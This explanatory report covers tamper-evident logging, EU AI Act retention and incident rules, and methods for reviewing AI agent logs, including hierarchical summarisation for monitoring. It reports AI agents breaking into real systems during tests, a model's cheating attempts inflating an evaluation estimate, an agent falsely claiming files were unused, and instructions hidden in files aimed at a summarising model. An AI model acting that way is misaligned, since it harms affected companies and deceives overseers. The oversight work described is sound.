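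Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a list of search results is complete. The harness marks each record of a deletion, and software marks every point in the tree that has a marked record below it. When the auditor asks for all deletions, the company can skip the unmarked branches, and the auditor can confirm from the hashes that those branches contain no marks. This would be useful in the storage job, where the auditor mostly cares about deletions rather than A's many searches. The proof covers only deletions that the harness logged and marked correctly.

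The prototype handled 1,750 records a second on one processor core in 2009, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The larger problem is that somebody has to ask for the proofs. If the company knows nobody will check a particular root, it can safely tamper with the records under that root. Auditors can check a random selection, which makes repeated tampering very risky.

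### Outside witnesses

Checking records against a Merkle tree takes little computation, but the engineer could still alter the records and build a new tree from them. To detect this, the auditor needs a root or latest hash from before the change, held by a witness, an outsider the engineer can't influence.

If a witness had received the hash `71c6` when B finished record 5, the rewritten chain ending in `d21a` would not match it. The witness should also keep the number of records, so that a checker knows how long the chain should be. Only the hash and the count leave the company, so the witness learns almost nothing about the files.

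Records remain unprotected until the company sends the next hash. If it sends one only at midnight, the engineer would have almost ten hours to rewrite the record of the storage job. A company could reasonably send a hash at the end of every job that deletes something or spends money, and send them less often for other work.

The witness can be a public log or a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. Crosby and Wallach mention printing the hash in a newspaper. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes sealing a whole agent session with a trusted timestamp and adding it to a Merkle tree for that customer. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its roots on a blockchain, which costs an estimated $2.30 for 100,000 events if it publishes a root every 100 events. The same paper concludes that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a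 public log or timestamping authority may be cheaper than a blockchain when both sides already trust one. A blockchain is worth considering mainly when two companies have never agreed on a neutral party.

#### Showing different people different histories

The company could also show different versions of B's log to different readers, which engineers call equivocation. It could show the auditor the original, which ends in `71c6`, and the sales department the altered one, which ends in `d21a`. Each version is a valid chain, so neither reader would find anything wrong by checking only their own copy.

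If the auditor and the sales department compare their latest hashes, they will see two different values for a chain of five records. They can't tell from the hashes which version is true, but if the company signed both, the two signatures prove that it gave out conflicting histories. If one reader has an older hash than the other, they can ask the company to prove that the newer log extends the older one. The company can't do this for two logs that disagree about record 3.

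The comparison works only if the readers share the signed hashes they receive. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives one pass it to several auditors, at least one of whom has to be honest. The company could instead publish every hash in one public place, which is simpler and harder for it to manipulate.

#### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. When someone visits a bank's website, their browser checks a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. An attacker who tricked or hacked one authority could obtain a certificate in the bank's name and impersonate the site, and the bank might never find out.

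Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Browsers can check this promise, and auditors check that entries are only added, never changed or removed. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

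Certificate Transparency also addresses missing records. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. Agent logs have no equivalent, since the storage service deletes a file whether or not B's harness recorded the request. The service could refuse any deletion that arrived without proof of logging, but requests would then be slower and would fail whenever the log was unavailable.

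### One chain for each agent

If all the agents share one chain, two agents working at the same time could link to the same previous record and split the chain, so a single program has to add the records one by one. Giving each agent its own chain avoids this, and C's log belongs to another company anyway. However, someone could then replace B's whole chain without changing the orchestrator's.

Links between the chains prevent this. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines exchange their latest hashes and store each other's. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a delegated task's record includes the hash of the request in the other agent's log. Shah and Kathrotia also record the hashes of what a subagent returns. The storage job could combine these ideas:

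1. The orchestrator's harness records the handoff to B and sends that record's hash with the task. B's first record includes it.
2. B's harness writes record 5 just before it contacts C, and sends `71c6` with the request. C's first record includes `71c6`.
3. When C finishes, its harness returns the length and latest hash of C's chain, and B's harness adds them to B's chain.
4. When B finishes, its harness does the same for the orchestrator. A's harness has already done so.

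The orchestrator's latest hash now depends on A's and B's chains and, through B's, on C's. The company can commit to the whole job by sending that one hash to a witness. If somebody later changes record 3, B's final hash will no longer match the one in the orchestrator's chain.

This arrangement also gives the outside firm independent evidence of the company's record. C's log contains `71c6`, which covers every deletion B made before the handoff, including that of the sales file. Even if the company rewrote all its own logs, it could not change the copy of `71c6` at the outside firm.

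The harnesses should exchange the hashes, because a model might miscopy a 64-character string or follow a hidden instruction to replace it. If a subagent crashes and never returns a hash, the orchestrator's harness should record that. If C replies to B and then keeps deleting for another hour, the hash B received doesn't cover the later records, so C's harness would have to send another hash when C stops.

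### Registering records with an independent service

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) generalizes the idea behind Certificate Transparency. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares it to using a notary. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a receipt. Anyone can later check the receipt without contacting the service. The statement can contain just a hash, so the company could register B's log without revealing which files B deleted.

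SCITT has more official backing than the agent drafts because the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. It was written with software components in mind, so several authors have drafted versions for agents. Toraman's draft would register one signed record per action, although its accompanying software doesn't yet produce every field that registration needs. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the company operating the agent sign the records while an independent custodian runs the service. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) separates a request the agent sent from a result somebody observed, which matters when the agent requests a deletion that the storage service might refuse.

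These drafts compete with each other, and none is a standard. Emirdag's version expired in October. Toraman notes that a registration receipt alone can't show that the service gives everyone the same log, because that also takes consistency proofs and regular monitoring.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests registering important records with several services and comparing the results. It acknowledges that this design cannot help if the storage service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. The draft expired in November.

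### Logging inside protected hardware

All the methods so far assume that the harness wrote the correct record. Special hardware can give some evidence that it did. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Through remote attestation, the hardware can prove to a distant checker which program is running and that nobody has modified it.

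If the outside firm ran C's harness this way, the storage company could confirm that it was the version both sides had agreed on and that it logs every tool call before running it. The firm couldn't secretly swap in a harness that left out deletions. This is the only method here that makes actions less likely to go unrecorded in the first place, but it works only if C can't act outside the harness. The log also wouldn't show what a script did after the harness started it.

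*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that protects agents even from the company that owns the servers. Starting a separate protected machine took about 18 seconds, so Omega runs many agents inside a single protected machine. The agents have the lowest level of access, and software at a higher level intercepts their operations, checks them against a policy and writes a tamper-evident log that the agents can't reach. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performed about as well as a system without this protection. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. It also assumes that a component that passes its initial check keeps behaving as expected.

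*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead repeats the check while agents run on high-performance computers. When it checked once a second, the system took about half a second on average to detect a problem. In the storage job, B needed only 0.2 seconds to delete the sales file. Checking ten times a second reduced the delay to about 0.05 seconds.

The measured costs of these designs are mostly small:

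| Design | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | The full recording system, without the blockchain fee |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 174 microseconds per request with one tool call | All its identity, permission and logging checks, on one laptop |
| *Attestation is All You Need* | 1.1% overhead with 10 agents, 4.0% with 500 | One check a second on a mixed workload |
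| Attested append-only memory, as cited in *Right to History* | About 4% overhead | Hardware-protected memory that software can add to but not rewrite |

A call to a model usually takes seconds, so an extra 174 microseconds hardly matters. Managing keys, finding a witness and persuading the other company to take part will probably be a bigger burden than the extra computing. For most companies, sending records to a separate machine and giving the latest hash to an outsider is a better first step than using protected hardware.

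### Erasing content without breaking the chain

A company may need to delete part of a log, for example because a person has a legal right to erasure. If the chain's hashes cover the full text of each record, nobody can check a record once its text is gone. The company can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. In Ruvalcaba's format, a record contains the hash of the content and details such as the time, the agent and the model, so the company can erase the content and every check on the chain still passes.

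Someone could still use the remaining hash to confirm a guess about the erased text. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number to the text before hashing it. If the company then erases the number along with the text, nobody can test a guess.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event with a different key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. Destroying a key doesn't erase the event, because all the keys come from one master secret and anyone who has it can compute the key again. The company also has to delete the encrypted text, including any backups.

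Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the company remove whole records. The harness marks the records the company must keep. Later, the company replaces an unmarked branch with a single hash and proves that the branch contained no marked records. It could drop A's old searches this way and still prove that it kept every record of B's deletions. *NovaFabric* also includes a method for removing data from a sealed session while keeping it verifiable. Whichever method the company uses, it should add a record of the erasure to the chain, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a proper erasure from an attempt to hide something.

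Passwords and access keys should never enter the log. The waxseal library can remove them before it computes the hash, so the original text never reaches the disk. But such filters can remove too much. Stone's draft requires software to blank out every input whose name contains "key", which would include a harmless input called `keywords`.

### A false record stays false

An intact chain with an outside witness shows that record 3 hasn't changed since the witness received the hash, but not that the record was true. If the harness wrote "OK" because B's script had finished, even though the storage service had refused half of the deletions, every later check would still pass. B's statement that the files were "no longer in use" would also pass, even if it was false. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. Toraman states that a valid record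 doesn't prove that its inputs were true or that a named person approved the action.

A successful check can make a false record more convincing, especially if the software displays only the word "verified". A message such as "unchanged since 14:10 on 3 November" would be better because it lets the reader see exactly what the software checked.

Preserving a false record is still useful, because its author can't quietly correct it later. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about SCITT, which makes people accountable for the statements they sign but doesn't stop them from signing false ones. If the storage service's log shows that it refused some of the deletions, the company can't change "OK" to "partly failed". It has to add a correction, and an investigator can see both the original claim and when the company changed its account.

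## Keeping the records: legal duties, access and privacy

A hash held by a witness can reveal changes to B's log, but it can't replace a log that the company has deleted. Some laws require companies to keep such logs, while others limit what they may keep about people. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for certain AI systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants and assessing credit. Annex I lists product laws, and AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover, such as a lift. Cutting storage costs is on neither list, so the storage company would not have to log anything under these rules unless it used the same agents to rank job applicants.

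*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice risks or substantial changes to the system and monitor it after its release and in daily use.

Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the minimum as six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

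The text the Council of the European Union published in 2024 also gives authorities access to a provider's logs if they make a reasoned request. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so an authority that investigated after three years could read about a system's design but might find no record of what it did. The six-month minimum for logs would be enough for the storage job, but if the missing file had fed an annual report, a company that kept logs only that long could have deleted them months before the report failed.

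*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Many guides still give the old date.

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
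| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The amendment kept the wording of the three articles but narrowed their reach. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the articles don't apply directly. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people at least as well as the Act does, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. It may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26.

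### What the Act leaves open for chains of agents

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Logs for other high-risk systems could meet the article's general purposes without a trace identifier, a chain of delegation or any protection against later changes.

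The Act's definition of a system is broad enough to cover agents, but it has no test for whether an orchestrator and its subagents form one system or several. If they are one system, its provider may have to log the handoff to B. If they are three systems, each provider could argue that a separate log with no links to the others is enough. In either case, C belongs to another firm, and the storage company has to keep only the logs under its own control.

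Article 25 partly solves this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it on the information and access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added models to this list and made breaches punishable by fines. Such an agreement could require shared trace identifiers and access to logs. But the companies would have to know each other in advance, and an agent may choose another company's agent during a job.

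#### The draft technical standards

Two unfinished standards add some detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also called prEN 18229-1, is a draft from Europe's standards bodies. VDE, a German technical association, says the draft is meant to be harmonised under the Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

The draft covers how to choose which events to log, how to review that choice over time, and how to store and protect the log. The clauses on retention, protection and privacy together fill less than a page. None of the headings mentions agents or links between systems, though the general clauses could apply to both.

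That draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard's scope as common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model. A shared information model could make different companies' logs easier to compare, but it would not by itself give the storage company a reference to C's records or a right to read them.

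*Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, June 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard, which would leave companies less than six months before the first logging duties apply. Companies whose agents already work with other firms' agents should probably agree on identifiers, retention and access in their contracts now.

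### Rules outside the AI Act

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends giving agents identities that make their actions traceable, and monitoring them after deployment. The framework fits the storage job better than the AI Act does because it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. But it is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to keep B's log.

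NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to US federal agencies' systems, and many companies also use it. It calls for audit records that show what happened, when and where, the event's source and outcome, and the identities involved. Each organisation sets its own retention period. A record of B's deletions could appear to meet the identity requirement even if it named only a shared service account. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and multi-agent systems. Those versions will be more useful if they require records to distinguish agents that share an account.

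Sector rules usually depend on the activity or the data, so they apply whether a person or an agent does the work:

- The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many records for three or six years. Their electronic systems must either prevent overwriting or keep an audit trail of changes and deletions.
- EU rules require firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep records of their orders for five years.
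- US health privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data.

These rules also limit what an agent may delete. Records that a company keeps only because the law requires it are likely to sit unchanged for years, and A searched for files that had done so. If the archive contained a broker's order records, B could break the law by deleting them, even if nobody in the company needed them anymore. The company should mark such files as protected and configure the storage service to block their deletion.

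### Incidents during internal tests

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether this duty covers internal tests, because OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the duties in Article 55 apply to models already on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. Aviation has no such gap, because independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

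Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), written before the break-in, gives reasons to read the exemption more narrowly. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". On this reading, the exemption would end when a company's staff started using a system, even if customers never could. Pistillo also notes that providers of models covered by Article 55 must manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release.

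The first argument is strongest for an agent that European staff use for ordinary work. It is weaker for a model still being tested, especially if the tests take place outside the EU. The second argument could cover a test of a model that later goes on sale, but the duty to report would then depend on a decision to sell that the company may not have made yet.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. Agents that break into another company's servers are clearly operating outside the laboratory, but the definition fits a planned trial better than an escape. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

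What counts as a serious incident is also unclear. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes data could qualify, but not every break-in would.

So far, the Commission has depended partly on what companies choose to tell it. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew. Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI also filed a formal report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no report for a later incident known as RubyGems.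 In *AI must remain under human direction*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines for its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must include the chain of events and the root cause. A company can't reconstruct either if it has already deleted its test logs, and Articles 19 and 26 don't clearly require it to keep them. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify how to report incidents in tests, for example through the Code. That guidance should also cover keeping the logs.

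### Reasons to keep less

Harms that surface late are the main reason to keep everything, but a complete log also contains information about people who did nothing wrong.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. It sets no fixed period for logs. People can ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, describes the AI Act's six-month period as a baseline for retention schedules. The storage company's agents are not high-risk, so it can't rely on that baseline and needs its own reason for every retention period it chooses.

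Employers can also use agent logs to monitor employees. B's log shows what B deleted, but the orchestrator's transcript shows what the employee asked for, how clearly, and how often they changed their mind. Over a year, a manager could use these transcripts to rank staff. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but that alone doesn't stop managers from misusing the logs. The company can keep records of B's deletions for a long time, because it has to account for them, and erase most of the employee's conversation much sooner.

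The outside firm could also refuse access to C's full log to protect trade secrets, since the log might reveal C's instructions, the firm's security measures or other customers' files. The firm could release only the entries linked to B's request. If the company suspected that the firm had left some out, the two could agree on an independent auditor to read the rest of the log.

Central logs also give power to whoever holds them. A company that ran agents for thousands of businesses could learn which suppliers those businesses used, what they paid and where they struggled, and could use this to compete with them. A government that obtained the logs could learn the same things.

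Chan and colleagues warn that agents might subtly favour their developers, as large online platforms have favoured their own products. Detailed logs would be among the best evidence of this, so deleting them all would protect the developer from scrutiny as well as protecting customers' privacy. It seems better for each business to hold its own logs and give outsiders only hashes, totals or selected records. This slows investigations across companies, but it prevents any one company from reading all the logs.

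### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A company can't guarantee that it will delete logs on schedule, because a court may order it to keep them. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days.

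The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts and many businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored none of their data. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

In October, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers identified. The general duty had overridden the deletion choices of a huge number of people who had no part in the dispute for about four and a half months.

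The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. This suggests that a sample could have met much of the publishers' need with less intrusion. But users who copied articles might have been more likely to delete their conversations, and a sample of what remained would miss those conversations.

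The same could happen with agents. If B ran on a hosted model, the model's provider might have copies of A's list and of any files B read. A court could order the provider to keep those copies even after the storage company had deleted its own. An agreement that the provider stores nothing would avoid this, but the provider would then have no second copy if the storage company lost or falsified its log.

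### Choosing who holds the log, who reads it and for how long

The storage company has to decide these questions before an incident, because everyone involved will have a stake in the answers afterwards. A team other than the one that built B should hold the log. Developers can see technical details of recent runs, but anyone who wants a full transcript should give a reason and get a second person's approval. The system should record each time someone opens a transcript. An AI monitor run by another company also counts as a reader, because it receives whatever text it checks.

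For the retention period, the company can start with how late a harm might appear and add time to investigate it. If the archive might feed annual reports, 15 months would be reasonable for the records that explain a deletion. One possible schedule is:

| Record | Who can read it | Kept for | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's deletions, with path, permission and confirmation | Investigators and auditors; each department for its own files | 15 months | Passwords and access keys |
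| B's inputs and stated reason | Investigators, with approval | 15 months | Passwords, keys and personal details unrelated to the deletion |
| The employee's conversation with the orchestrator | Investigators, with approval | The final instruction for 15 months, the rest for 30 days | The employee's name, replaced by a code |
| A's searches | Developers | 30 days | File contents |

Removing details before storage protects people better than hiding them from certain readers, because nobody can later leak the details or obtain them by demand. But removal is permanent, so the company should remove only details that no investigation would need. File paths have to stay, even if some contain a person's name. The log can identify each employee by a code, and the company can store the list that matches codes to names separately and let an investigator consult it when the identity matters. If the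 hash chain contains only hashes of the text, the company can erase the text at the end of each retention period without breaking the chain.

The company also needs a way to pause deletion for a dispute or an investigation. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can order some companies to retain data it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office mainly supervises systems built by the maker of the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If the storage company has linked its records properly, it can pause deletion for one trace identifier and let everyone else's records expire on schedule.

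## Reading raw records or summaries

An investigator with permission to open every record of the storage job still needs time to read them. This is manageable for an ordinary run. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a median of 59 actions, which a patient person could probably read in about an hour. B's run is much longer. Suppose A's list has 4,000 files, and B deletes 3,800 of them itself and passes 200 to C. If each tool call and its result take up about 100 words, the deletions alone fill 380,000 words, which take about 26 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The investigator would spend nearly all of that time on lines that differ only in the file path.

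Logs of open-ended work are harder to read because the steps vary and the reader has to work out why the agent took each one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs.

Companies also have too many runs to read. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems on the internet. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person 23,500 hours, or almost 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic used an AI agent to search them and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and when Anthropic scanned those in August, it found a fourth incident.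 The first search missed this incident because it never covered the transcript, not because a summary left it out. A reader therefore needs to know how the records were chosen before judging how well they were summarised.

### Four forms of the same record

A company can give its reader the full transcript, a filtered list of actions, a summary written by a separate model, or a graph that links each conclusion to its evidence.

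| Form | What the reader can miss | How to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Details buried among thousands of similar lines, and anything in another agent's transcript | Add a few known oddities to a copy and see whether readers find them |
| Filtered list of actions | Instructions, inputs and reasons, plus any kind of action the filter's author didn't think of | Look for actions with no visible cause, and read a random sample of what the filter removed |
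| Summary by a separate model | Exact names and numbers, doubts, and the difference between a fact and the agent's opinion | Pick random log entries and check the summary against them |
| Graph | Evidence that the software failed to link or linked wrongly | Look for claims with no evidence, and open the records behind the links |

The full transcript is the best evidence, but only for the parts that somebody reads carefully. After reading through a thousand harmless deletions, most people would start to skim and could easily miss one deleted file that was never on A's list. Software can find that file in a second by comparing the deletions with A's list.

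A filtered list works well for this kind of question. Ordinary software can pick out every deletion, payment or message to an outsider, and it gives the same result each time. For B's run, it could reduce 3,800 lines to a count for each folder, followed by the request to C. But a filter that keeps only changes would remove A's search, where the mistake began, so the reader would see thousands of deletions but not why B chose those files.

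A list of results can mislead even when every line is correct. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Someone who saw only which tasks the model had passed would have had no reason to doubt the larger number. METR considers the measurement very uncertain, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left some of the longest tasks with no data.

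A summary by a separate model is easier to read than either of these, and it can include the reasons that a filter removes. Its most dangerous mistakes are small changes of meaning. For example, "B removed 3,800 unused files" presents as fact B's unsupported claim that the files were "no longer in use". A reader would have no reason to suspect the change, so the summariser's instructions should require it to attribute every such claim and cite the record it came from.

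The summariser can also interpret the agent's actions too charitably, as AI analysts sometimes did in METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A transcript also includes text from web pages and files that the agent read, which could contain instructions aimed at whatever model reads it next. It is safer to use a different model from the one under review, give the summariser no tools, and have a person compare some summaries with their transcripts.

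### Working back from a conclusion

A reader who wants to know whether the files were really unused doesn't need B's whole run, only the evidence behind that claim. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that organises an agent's session around such claims. They built it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. LEDGER runs beside the agent, which needs no changes, and works in four steps:

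1. Small programs called hooks run at fixed moments, such as before and after a tool call, and save what happened. LEDGER also copies the agent's transcript, because the hooks can miss some actions.
2. Ordinary software turns the transcript into standard records. If a line is missing or in an unfamiliar format, the software notes this instead of silently dropping it.
3. A tracing agent groups the records into units of evidence, such as a command with its output. It then groups those units into phases of work, such as planning, inspection, validation or a final claim. Files, plots and tables have their own places in the graph.
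4. The tracing agent adds links between these parts. A plan can frame later work, a step can use or produce a file, a result can inform another step, a test can check a change, and evidence can support a claim.

The first two steps copy and sort what the software captured, but the last two are a model's interpretation and deserve less trust. A reader can click on any part of the graph to open the records behind it, and can inspect how the tracing agent built the graph. This helps distinguish the traced agent's mistakes from the tracing agent's.

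For the storage job, part of such a graph might look like this:

```
Claim: "4,000 unused files removed"
  removed:  supported by B's deletions and C's reply
  unused:   supported by A's list of old files
              produced by A's search for files unchanged for a year
            checked by nothing
```

The last line is the most useful because it shows that the usage check was missing. The sales department would still have lost its file, but an investigator could have found the weak point in minutes.

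The graph could also hide it if the tracing agent linked the word "unused" to the storage service's confirmations, which prove that B deleted the files but not that nobody needed them. A reader who saw a "checked by" link and looked no further would be worse off than one with no graph. Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid, not as evidence. They suggest that future versions should show which links a model inferred and highlight unsupported claims and unchecked files.

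#### What the two examples show

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent cleaned an hourly air-quality dataset and described the daily pattern of pollution. Its first script failed because it needed optional software that wasn't installed. LEDGER's graph linked the error to the repair and the successful second run. It also linked the agent's conclusion back through a plot and tables to the original data. A final report could easily have omitted the failed run, but a careful reader might want to know what the repair changed.

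In the second session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, an open-source Python library. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in a set order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, added code for that case, and ran a new test. The agent's final message reported one passing test run. A reviewer could see from the graph that the first run had covered the main behaviour and the later run had covered the missing points.

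These examples show that LEDGER can connect a conclusion to the right records in a fairly short session by one agent, but not that it helps people catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe no false final claim in either session, and they did not compare people who used the graph with people who read the transcript. They also leave it to later work to test whether LEDGER would build the same graph twice from the same session.

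A convincing test would use sessions with known mistakes and randomly give each reviewer a transcript, a summary or a graph, with the same time limit. It should count the mistakes reviewers miss and the correct work they reject. Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a tidy graph might save time by making reviewers too trusting.

### Summaries of summaries

A model can't usefully summarise a week of work by hundreds of agents in one go. In hierarchical summarisation, it summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic applied this method to models that operate a computer. They present it as promising early research with room to improve. The method can reveal patterns that are easy to miss when checking interactions one at a time, because each step may look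 harmless alone. For example, ten thousand clicks on an advertisement may be fraud, even though a single click wouldn't be suspicious.

The storage company could apply it to its own agents like this:

1. Software cuts each transcript into pieces short enough for a model to read carefully.
2. A model summarises each piece. Its instructions list what it must keep, such as deletions, uses of special permissions and contact with outsiders.
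3. The model combines these into one summary for each run, so the orchestrator, A and B have one each.
4. It combines those into a summary of the whole job.
5. A person reads the job summary, chooses anything worrying, and follows it back down to the transcript.

The last step works only if each summary keeps the identifiers of the records it summarizes. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads "B contacted an outside service" has to search the whole transcript to find out what B asked for.

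#### How much each layer loses

The storage job has three layers of summary: pieces, runs and the whole job. Suppose each layer keeps an important detail, such as the request to C, with probability 0.9. If the layers make their mistakes independently, the probability that the detail reaches the top is:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729
```

The job summary therefore includes the request about 73% of the time. If the job has ten such details, the chance that all ten survive is 0.729 to the power of ten, or about 4%. A fourth layer, such as a weekly overview, would reduce the chance that any one detail survives to 66%. For a detail to survive three layers 95% of the time, each layer would have to keep it about 98.3% of the time.

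Real layers are unlikely to be independent. If the same model writes all of them, a detail it considered important enough to keep once will probably seem important again, so more than 73% of details might survive. But the same kinds of detail would then be lost every time, and people who read only the summaries would never learn about them. Details can also become vaguer as they move up. "Deleted `/archive/sales/2024-q3.csv`" may become "deleted old sales files" and then "cleaned up the archive". The last version still mentions the deletion, but the sales department couldn't tell from it that their file was deleted.

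The company could have two models summarise everything and keep whatever either one mentions. If their mistakes were independent, each layer would lose a detail only 1% of the time, and 97% of details would survive three layers. Two similar models would probably miss many of the same details, though, so the real gain would be smaller. It would be cheaper to have ordinary software copy the most important facts, such as the number of deletions, the permissions that B used and the name of every outside service, straight from the log to the top of the job summary.

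#### Anthropic's use of the method

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to help monitor agents inside the company. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a shortened version of the company's August 2026 description. AI monitors first check a large part of the agents' work after it happens. A second stage removes common false alarms, and a hierarchical summarisation tool then passes the most concerning actions to researchers, who review around 50 runs a week by hand.

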